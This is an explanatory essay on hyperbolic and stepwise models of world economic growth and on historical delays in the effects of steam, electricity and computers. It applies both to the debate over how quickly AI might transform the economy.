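An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double. If *y* is its size, then d*y*/d*t* = *s*·*y*, where *s* is a constant growth rate. Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size, needs one more parameter, *B*:

d*y*/d*t* = *s*·*y*^(1+*B*)

The growth rate is now *s*·*y*^*B*. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *B* is 0, the equation describes ordinary exponential growth.

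For any *B* above 0, the solution is *y* = [*sB*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*), where *T* is the date at which *y* becomes infinite. Each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before. With *B* = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for the world economy, this fraction is 0.68. A 20-year doubling is then followed by doublings of about 14, 9, 6 and 4 years, and the infinite series, including the first 20 years, adds up to 63 years.

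| *B* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years from the start of a 20-year doubling to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 299 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 126 |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 63 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 |

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. *Doomsday* argued that creatures able to communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster, whereas biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. The best fit had a *B* very close to 1 and a typical error of about 7%. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

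They meant the date partly as a joke, but they also wanted governments to limit population growth. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the same doomsday to within 30 years. Extended backward, the curve put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The predicted doomsday is now weeks away. The formula gives about 200 billion people at the start of 2026, but the actual population was a little over eight billion.

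### Why growth might feed on itself

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve a fuller economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. Kremer assumed that for most of history, extra output supported a larger population without making anyone much richer. The larger population then had still more ideas.

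A simple version of the model shows why growth would be hyperbolic. Output is *A*·*P*^*α*, where *A* is technology, *P* is population and *α* is less than 1 because land is limited. If income per person stays at subsistence, *A*·*P*^(*α*−1) must stay constant, so population grows 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, *g*·*P*, then population grows at the rate *g*·*P*/(1 − *α*). Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth with *B* = 1. Roodman reports that Kremer's own estimate of *B*, using population data up to 1960, was 1.22.

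The feedback doesn't require people to live at subsistence. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) plain-language companion to his paper, describes an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to four units. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input, raising each from two to six, and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

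Standard growth theory rules out this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, technology improves at a fixed rate however rich society becomes, and that rate eventually determines how fast the economy grows. Roodman considers a fixed rate implausible over thousands of years, since richer societies spend more on research. Growth can accelerate even when new ideas become harder to find, as long as research spending rises quickly enough.

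### Roodman's random histories

Roodman's main contribution was to add chance to the growth curve. In his model, the growth rate equals *s*·*y*^*B*, plus a constant for depreciation, plus a random shock at every moment. A plague makes the economy smaller, which slows its later growth, while a lucky invention does the opposite. Small differences can therefore have very large effects. He simulated twenty histories, starting from the estimated output of 10,000 BC. One exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not exploded by AD 5000.

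With data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019 output, the median simulated history reached infinite output in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching it was about one in 10^69, but that assumes the equation is right, and the chance that it's wrong is far larger.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new inventions take time to spread and the supply of energy limits what an economy on Earth can produce. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, a simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and that it could grow or shrink far more than a forecast of steady growth would suggest.

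### What happened after 1960

Population growth stopped following the curve soon after von Foerster and his colleagues published their article. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Whatever the cause, Kremer's loop requires extra output to lead to extra people, and in richer societies it no longer did.

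Output growth slowed less, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up with rich ones, but it stopped accelerating. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, slightly longer than the average doubling in the previous half-century. In countries at the technological frontier, which cannot grow by catching up, growth has been steady for much longer. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

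Roodman's curve does not fit this period well. With data through 2019, his median forecast has world output becoming infinite in 2047, 28 years later. On that path, the equation without its shocks would have output growing at about 6.5% a year by 2019, but actual growth since 2000 averaged about 3.7%. When he stopped the data in 2000, the median forecast was 2031, 31 years later, so in 19 years that date came only three years closer. The forecast dates from 2020, when he wrote the paper, although the preprint was posted in May 2026.

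Roodman himself reports that the model fits poorly. He repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and simulated what came next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90% of the simulations, while every figure since 1990 was low compared with the simulations. The industrial revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model would predict, and recent growth has been slower.

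He defends the model by pointing out that earlier slowdowns also ended, and that economists can explain acceleration more simply than steady growth. These are good reasons not to assume that growth will stay at 3% forever. They give less support to a particular date for the next acceleration, especially as population growth, one of the main causes of earlier accelerations, is slowing.

### A sequence of growth modes

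*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a series of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant exponential growth. Each mode is much faster than the last. The figures below come from the May 2000 revision, which covers two million years with three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Doublings of world output |
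|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The last row looks wrong, since world output has never doubled every 6.3 years and industry was important long before 2020. It makes sense only with Hanson's account of how one mode replaces another. He combines the output of an old mode, *x*, and a new one, *y*, with the formula

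(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The economy's growth rate is then a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights proportional to *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. If the substitution parameter *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. If it is higher, the new mode replaces the old one, which makes the transition sharp. The transition is gradual when *a* is between 0 and 1, because the two modes then support each other.

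Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for farming, which means that farming would have had 84% of the weight in the growth rate once it was twice as large as hunting. He finds this reasonable, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. His estimate for industry is 0.094, so industry has only 52% of the weight when it is twice as large as the old mode, and would have to be about fifty million times as large to reach 84%. Hanson suggests that better farming freed workers for factories while industrial technology improved farms, so the two grew together. On this view, the world is still in the middle of the industrial transition, and growth should keep rising towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

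The world economy has recently grown more slowly than Hanson's preferred version of the steps predicts. In that model, the two growth modes are equal in size in 2020, and the economy is doubling about every 12.5 years. The actual doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Recent growth is also a problem for Roodman's curve.

Hanson suggests that growth jumps because some ways of growing are impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He then estimates how fast the next mode would grow if the speed-up were as large as earlier ones. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He gets a third ratio by comparing hunting with the period before it, when the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Applied to industry's growth rate, the three ratios imply that the economy would double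 every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks in the next mode.

In Hanson's illustration, a new mode of this kind first has a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. His dates for the transition are much less precise than his growth rates. The dates range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumes the modes have in common, and two had already passed when he wrote.

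The estimate of a doubling time in weeks depends heavily on the choice of formula. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which adds a mode between farming and industry with a doubling time of 58 years. This formula fits the record almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it allows the next mode's doubling time to be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling is roughly where Christiano's slow takeoff begins.

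The four-term version also did better in Hanson's own historical test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow by a factor of 35 over the next century, while the three-mode version predicted a factor of 22. Output actually grew by a factor of 37. Hanson still preferred the three-mode version because he found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. In the abstract of the paper's December 2000 version, he claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

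### How reliable are the ancient figures?

Both readings depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely, directly or through other scholars, on a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the period after 10,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The early output figures add little independent information. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a person in 10,000 BC and reaches only $467 by AD 1, so nearly all the growth he records in those ten thousand years comes from population growth.

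Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before 1700 can depend on one uncertain number, the world population in AD 1. Roodman's population series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 168 million in AD 1 and 603 million in 1700. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 920 years afterwards, a clear acceleration long before industry. But Roodman adopts an uncertainty range of 75% either way for the AD 1 figure. If the true figure was at the top of that range, 294 million, population doubled about every 1,600 years in both periods, and growth before 1700 would look exponential.

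Roodman tested whether errors in the old data would change his results. He lowered all the early figures together, then raised them all together, and the median date of the projected explosion moved only a few years, to 2050 or 2043. This shows that the long-term estimate of *B* doesn't depend on the general level of the ancient data, but not that growth was speeding up before 1700, because an error in the figure for a single date can create or remove an apparent acceleration between two periods.

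Garfinkel also fitted a curve to only the population data up to 1700. His estimate of *B* lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, so he couldn't rule out simple exponential growth. Yakovenko re-fitted the historical record in 2025 and also found exponential growth at first, with hyperbolic growth only from about 1700. If that is right, the long smooth curve comes mainly from the last three centuries and has been extended backwards over data too poor to contradict it.

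Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology, where researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to how many people lived in a region. Some regions seem to have had a burst of growth around the start of intensive agriculture, which is at least weak evidence against a steadily accelerating curve. But farming also changed what people left behind, and Garfinkel estimated a roughly one-in-three chance that these data are useless for the question.

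### A one-off transition or a long acceleration

Garfinkel suggests instead that the industrial revolution was a phase transition, in which the economy moved from one set of growth dynamics to another over a few centuries. On this view, the growth rate rose because some barrier disappeared or some new feedback began. This does not require the rate to have been rising beforehand or to rise again. Such a transition can still be gradual for the people living through it, as it was in Britain.

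He gives several reasons for taking this view seriously. Most prominent economic historians favour it. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much anyone could produce. China had about thirty times as many people as Britain, yet Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions, which is hard to explain if invention depends on population size. Modern countries of similar size can also grow at very different rates. South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea for much of its history, which shows how much bad institutions can hold back an economy.

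Garfinkel adds a thought experiment, which he admits is unfair to Kremer. He imagines an Earth in 10,000 BC with as many hunter-gatherers as there are people today. With slightly different assumptions about how earlier discoveries affect later ones, Kremer's theory implies that they would soon have innovated faster than we do. Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that these too may improve faster when more societies try different arrangements. This reply makes the theory more flexible but also harder to test.

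Christiano, who commented at length on Garfinkel's essay, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to show an acceleration. He didn't think this helped the case for steps much, because the same figures had been one of the main problems for the smooth curve, which predicts faster growth in the Middle Ages than they show. Without them, forecasters have to rely on what they found plausible beforehand and on the clear acceleration since 1500.

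Christiano thinks the smooth curve was more plausible a priori because it has fewer parameters. A model with three exponential modes can fit almost any accelerating history, since the person fitting it can choose when each mode takes over and how fast it grows. Hanson's best single hyperbola had an average error of 10%, far worse than his three-mode model, but the three-mode model has eight parameters, while the hyperbola has three and Roodman's random version of it has four. Christiano also argues that people consider the three-mode model only because of a traditional belief in two great revolutions, and that anyone who distrusts ancient population figures should distrust this belief too.

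Garfinkel answered that historians' accounts rest on more than estimates of total output. Foragers could not accumulate tools and animals as farmers did, and farmers could not draw on coal or organised research. He would be surprised if one equation with a few fixed numbers described all three kinds of society. Christiano replied that a list of differences doesn't explain a jump. If seven features of the economy changed independently, their combined effect would be gradual. Garfinkel agreed that he had no satisfying explanation of why they changed together, but thought they had, within the same few centuries.

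The dispute about parameters is partly about what the model is for. A simple equation is a good starting point when the same causes operate throughout the period. Garfinkel worries more generally that a hyperbola will often be the simplest acceptable fit for anything whose growth has recently sped up, and that extending it will usually give a bad forecast. The failed doomsday prediction of 1960 is only one example, and nobody in the exchange had counted how often such extrapolations fail.

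### How large *B* has to be

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had concentrated on the wrong hypothesis. Much of the essay tests whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (*B* = 1), but any value above 0 makes growth accelerate and sends the curve to infinity. Evidence against Kremer's exact figure is therefore not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that whether *B* is above 0 was the more important question and that his essay had been confusing on this point.

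For a forecaster, though, it matters how far *B* is above 0. If *B* were 0.1, which is well inside Garfinkel's range for the period before 1700, each doubling of the economy would take only 7% less time than the last. An economy whose next doubling takes 20 years would then reach infinity in about three centuries. Growth would be accelerating, but people living through it would hardly notice. A forecast of dramatic change this century requires a *B* closer to Roodman's 0.55, and the evidence for a value that high comes mostly from the centuries around the industrial revolution.

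Recent work on productivity complicates both readings. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a steady percentage. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds instead that it rises by a steady amount, so its percentage growth falls as its level rises. An increase of 2, for example, is 2% growth from a level of 100 but only 1% from a level of 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find the same pattern across countries and periods. If this is right, growth within a modern period is slower than both exponential and hyperbolic growth.

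Philippon does find that, over the longer past, the yearly increments in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These dates don't refute Hanson's, because productivity is only one part of world output, which also depends on how many people work and with how much capital. But Hanson finds one transition since the Middle Ages and Philippon finds three in under three hundred years, so the number of transitions depends on the measure.

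### What each reading implies for AI

On the single-curve reading, the slower growth since the 1960s is a pause that began when people stopped turning higher output into larger families. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for the acceleration to resume, and an economy that can build more AI workers could in principle restore the link between higher output and more workers. Growth would then pick up over several doublings. With *B* = 0.55, a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 years. This counts as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, as would any curve with *B* up to 2. It would still be very quick, with about five and a half years between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling.

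In Hanson's view, the next mode would begin as a small part of the economy already growing at the new rate. He looked for such a sign before the last transition and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He also noted that computer hardware was doubling every one to two years when he wrote. Most fast-growing things slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them, so not every such trend marks the start of a new mode.

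How sharply the new mode took over would depend on whether AI replaced human work or needed it. The first section's simple takeoff model, which adds AI output to human output, is Hanson's formula with *a* = 1. If AI needed a lot of human work alongside it, *a* would be lower and the transition more gradual, as with industry. If AI competed with people for the same resources and did everything they did, the better precedent would be farming, which displaced hunting. We have one historical example of each, so we can't tell from the growth record which one AI will resemble.

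Christiano describes a similar process without separate modes. An automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years might add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output, and ten points a year or two later. He thought people and machines would depend on each other enough to make a fast takeoff, in his sense, unlikely.

If the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, it gives much less guidance. It shows that an economy can move to a higher rate of growth when a barrier is removed. We need evidence about AI and the modern economy to tell whether human labour is another such barrier and whether AI will remove it. Garfinkel still thought that someone who believed in two past jumps should give more than a 50% chance to at least one more at some point.

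### What two or three transitions can establish

Past accelerations refute one argument against transformative AI, which is that the world economy has always grown at about its present rate and so always will. Even the sceptics agree that growth rose greatly around the industrial revolution. An economist in 1700 who based a forecast on the previous thousand years would have badly underestimated growth over the next three hundred.

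They give much less information about the size of the next jump. Hanson's estimate of one to two weeks comes from three ratios, one of which concerns the size of animal brains. Even if the next ratio comes from the same distribution as these three, as Hanson assumes, the next doubling time is as likely to fall outside his range as inside it. A new draw has a 2/(*n* + 1) chance of falling outside the range of *n* earlier ones, which is one half when *n* is 3. It is also doubtful that the brains of early animals, the spread of farming and the arrival of AI belong to one distribution.

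The base rate for another major acceleration depends on whether we count time in years or in doublings of world output. Since 10,000 BC, output has doubled about fifteen and a half times, and there has been one major acceleration, or two if the rise of farming falls within the period. Counting in years gives a chance of 1 or 2% per century. Christiano prefers to count in doublings because he expects the wait for an acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. At today's pace, output doubles about five times a century, so a constant chance per doubling gives a 28 to 48% chance of an acceleration in the next hundred years.

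The same few events therefore support a forecast of about 1% or nearly 50%. Counting in doublings makes sense if a larger economy produces more attempts at fundamental innovation, as Kremer's theory and Hanson's idea of a minimum scale both suggest, but less sense if accelerations come from rare accidents of politics and geography. Christiano would now raise the chance of stagnation somewhat, because growth has not accelerated for several decades. He uses the historical record mainly to keep an open mind while he looks at what is happening in technology.

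## What do steam, electricity and computers suggest about the pace of change?

Figures for world output show that growth has sped up before, but not how long a single invention takes to make people more productive. Economists have studied that delay most closely for steam, electricity and computers, which they call general-purpose technologies. Each was crude at first, improved for decades and was eventually used across most of the economy, but had its full effect there only after people had rebuilt other things around it. Forecasters who expect AI to change the world gradually usually argue from these three cases, most often electricity.

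### How fast industrial Britain grew

Economic historians reconstruct the output of early industrial Britain from incomplete records, then use a method called growth accounting to divide its growth among its causes. In the version that Nicholas Crafts of the London School of Economics applied to Britain,

growth of output = 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

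The weights are roughly the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Growth in total factor productivity is the growth that the other two terms leave unexplained, including much of the benefit of better technology.

The standard estimates around 1980 showed productivity growth rising from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% between 1800 and 1830. Crafts and another economic historian, Knick Harley, then revised the figures downward, arguing that earlier work had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives the revised accounts, in per cent a year.

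| Period | Total output growth | Part from productivity | Part from labour | Part from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–80 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1831–73 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1873–99 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1899–1913 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

On these figures, the same labour and capital produced only about 17% more in 1831 than in 1780. The economy grew faster than before mainly because it had more workers and more capital. Crafts (2019) reports that new estimates by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues for the years before 1855, based on what the economy produced, confirm the earlier findings.

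The industrial revolution is one of the two events used to define transformative AI, yet British growth at its fastest was about a tenth of the 20 to 30% a year in Cotra's definition. AI could therefore eventually have effects as large as the industrial revolution's without producing the growth rates that many takeoff forecasts describe.

### Why steam took eighty years

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800 Britain still got 120,000 horsepower from water and only 35,000 from steam. Steam matched water in 1830, at 160,000 horsepower each, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. By 1870 steam supplied nine-tenths of the power, but almost half of that steam power went to mines and cotton mills. Farming, and services other than transport, had hardly begun to use steam.

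Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. He counted the gains from giving each worker more steam power and from that power becoming cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period, that saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. The table shows his totals, in percentage points a year.

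| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to British growth peaked between 1850 and 1870, which was 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Even then, steam was far from the main source of growth.

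Much of the delay came from the running cost of early steam engines. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in 1800 and about the same in 1830. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned two and a half times as much coal as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the century, but textile mills could not run them economically until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure worked until around 1850. A mill owner who kept a water wheel in 1820 may have done so because water power was cheaper.

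Railways spread much faster than stationary steam engines. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, the main routes were in place by the early 1850s, and by 1855 Britain's railway capital was worth 30% of a year's national output. In their first twenty years, railways added four times as much to growth as all the stationary engines did. Railway companies built a new system around the steam engine, while mill owners had to fit it into businesses that already had a source of power. New AI businesses might likewise grow faster than established firms can adapt.

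Crafts's account is more reliable about when steam had its effect than about how large that effect was. He did not measure spillovers, the benefits that steam brought to people who neither made nor paid for it. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but perhaps much larger afterwards, when better engines and steamships allowed bigger factories and more specialised trade. Including them would increase the estimated effect and probably put even more of it in the second half of the century. His method also does not show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, since investors would have spent their money on something else.

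### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of slow change. Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took about two more decades to reach 50%. David imagined an observer in 1900 noticing that dynamos (electric generators) were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

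The delay came partly from how factories had been designed for steam. A single large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. According to the History News Network, owners therefore built factories on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Many early users of electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. They paid for new equipment, but the work went on much as before.

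The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. The machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so engineers could arrange them in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. That required new factories, and an owner with a sound old building had little reason to abandon it. Managers also had to learn by experiment how to run the new plants, where workers had more autonomy and had to be hired and trained differently.

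David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War. They trace this to the new kind of factory, which needed less fixed capital and produced more per worker in many industries. The surge came about forty years after the first electric generating stations.

Less than 5% of factory power was electric in 1900, so David's observer had little reason to expect an effect on national productivity yet. Two delays made up the forty years. It took a long time for most factories to install motors, and many then had to be redesigned before the motors brought their full benefit. AI might shorten the first delay a great deal and the second much less.

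### Computers and the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. David tried to explain this observation, which became known as the Solow paradox, in his article. David pointed out that about as much time had passed since the first microprocessors as between the first generating stations and 1900. If computers followed the same course as dynamos, their benefits were still to come.

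American productivity growth did pick up a few years later. Output per worker in the business sector, excluding farms, grew by 1.36% a year between 1974 and 1990 and by 2.43% a year between 1996 and 2001. In the accounts that Crafts used, computers, software and telecommunications equipment contributed 1.79 percentage points of the 2.43%.

The same accounts weaken the productivity paradox. Information technology already contributed 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, which was half of all growth in output per worker and well above steam's highest contribution. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, thinks this adds slightly less than 0.2 points. Crafts therefore suggests that the puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers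 so soon.

Another explanation is that productivity statistics are misleading while firms adapt to a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a week, then assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new system. Output falls to 90, and the statistics show a 10% drop in productivity. But the firm has also produced a better way of working, which is valuable but isn't recorded in any accounts. When the ten return to their old jobs and output rises to 120, measured productivity jumps by a third, and part of that gain is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

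Official figures can therefore underestimate the benefits of a technology at first and overestimate its later growth. Forecasters should be careful with this explanation, because early productivity figures for a useless technology would look just as weak. Evidence that firms are spending heavily on redesigning their work, and that the first to finish are outperforming their competitors, would help distinguish a useful technology from a useless one.

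The delay before a large effect seems to have become shorter with each technology.

| Technology | Start | Large measured effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 80–100 years |
| Electricity | Generating stations, 1881 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | Microprocessor, about 1970 | 1996–2001 | About 25 years |

This pattern depends on starting dates that are hard to defend, so it is weak support for predicting a delay of ten or fifteen years for AI. Steam engines existed long before Watt's, and counting from the electronic computers of the 1940s would double the delay for computers. AI could be dated from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which would mean the delay has barely begun, or from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, which would mean it has already lasted seventy years.

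### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

They begin by separating the stages between a technical advance and its effect on the world. The table uses examples from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, and lists the kind of evidence that bears on each stage.

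| Stage | What happens | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a more capable method | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies turn it into a product | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals |
| Adoption | People and firms start using it | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys of use |
| Diffusion | Firms, laws and habits change around it | Software tailored to each user | Productivity and other economic data |

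Rapid progress at one stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. It is a much weaker test of whether a model can prepare a legal filing, which requires judgment about strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the later stages can move only as fast as people and organisations do. They examined about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution was a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that tests don't catch. One tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developer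 had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would often mean that the doctor suspected an infection.

Developers also have to learn from real use. The program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let unskilled software practise on public roads. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what it can share with an AI company. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, may therefore have to learn from its own mistakes.

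Finally, they argue that AI fits the historical pattern. A company can release a program to billions of people in a day, but users still need time to change their routines and learn when to trust it. They also expect people to move to other work as AI takes over particular tasks. Automating a task makes it cheap, so people will spend a growing share of their money on what AI can't yet do.

The distinction between capability and economic effect is sound, and the history of electricity supports the claim that organisations can delay the effects of a useful technology for decades. Steam is weaker evidence because the delay was largely in inventing the technology rather than adopting it. AI methods and prices have improved much faster than steam engines did, and Crafts notes that the age of steam had nothing like Moore's law, the rapid doubling of the number of components on a chip. The argument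 therefore depends mainly on whether organisations will have to reorganise as slowly for AI as they did for electric motors.

### Why AI might spread differently

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance much faster, replied with the writer Scott Alexander in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will set the pace. A hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

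On this view, the reason is that AI is general and can communicate in ordinary language. An electric motor was useful only in a suitable machine, but a lawyer can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal. People already have the phones, computers and internet connections they need, so AI can reach most offices without anything like the construction of a power grid.

This is a good argument about adoption, but it doesn't show how fast organisations will change. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may catch a mistake, but the hospital still has the same staff, appointments and procedures. The doctor is much like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shaft.

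Unlike electric motors, AI might also help with the reorganisation, by writing software that connects old systems, turning unwritten routines into instructions or planning a new factory. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help with the engineering and the paperwork. It also doubts that AI will always need so much practice. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades spent developing self-driving AI may reflect how inefficiently current systems learn, and better ones might need far less experience.

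Some obstacles would remain. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise have become obvious. Even with a better plan for replacing it, many institutions would still have to agree. AI could plausibly turn a ten-year reorganisation into a three-year one where the main work is design and programming, but save little time where it is negotiation or construction.

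The AI Futures Project puts most weight on what happens inside AI companies. Their employees are expert users, already use the companies' own systems at work, and face little regulation when they try a new model. If AI greatly accelerated these companies' research, its abilities could improve rapidly while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Other organisations might then receive much more capable AI than the systems they had been struggling to adopt. A later section examines whether research bottlenecks would prevent this.

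Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard self-improving AI as central to the dispute, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in the need for real-world data and the work of deploying it. A better technical design, in their view, would not remove those limits. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI does learn to improve itself. If it is wrong, they say, they will probably be wrong about almost everything rather than slightly off. Someone unsure which side is right should therefore be wary of predicting a moderately fast transition as a compromise, since neither side expects one.

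### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement in Asterisk with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as they can but faster and more cheaply, including learning new tasks and working without supervision. Both groups expect AI to behave as a normal technology until something like that exists. Until then, they think industries will hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what is needed to use them, and people whose tasks AI takes over will usually find other work.

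They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. Workers displaced by electric machinery could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. Strong AGI would, by definition, be able to learn the new jobs at least as quickly as people. The history of steam and electricity doesn't show what happens then, because neither technology could compete for every kind of work.

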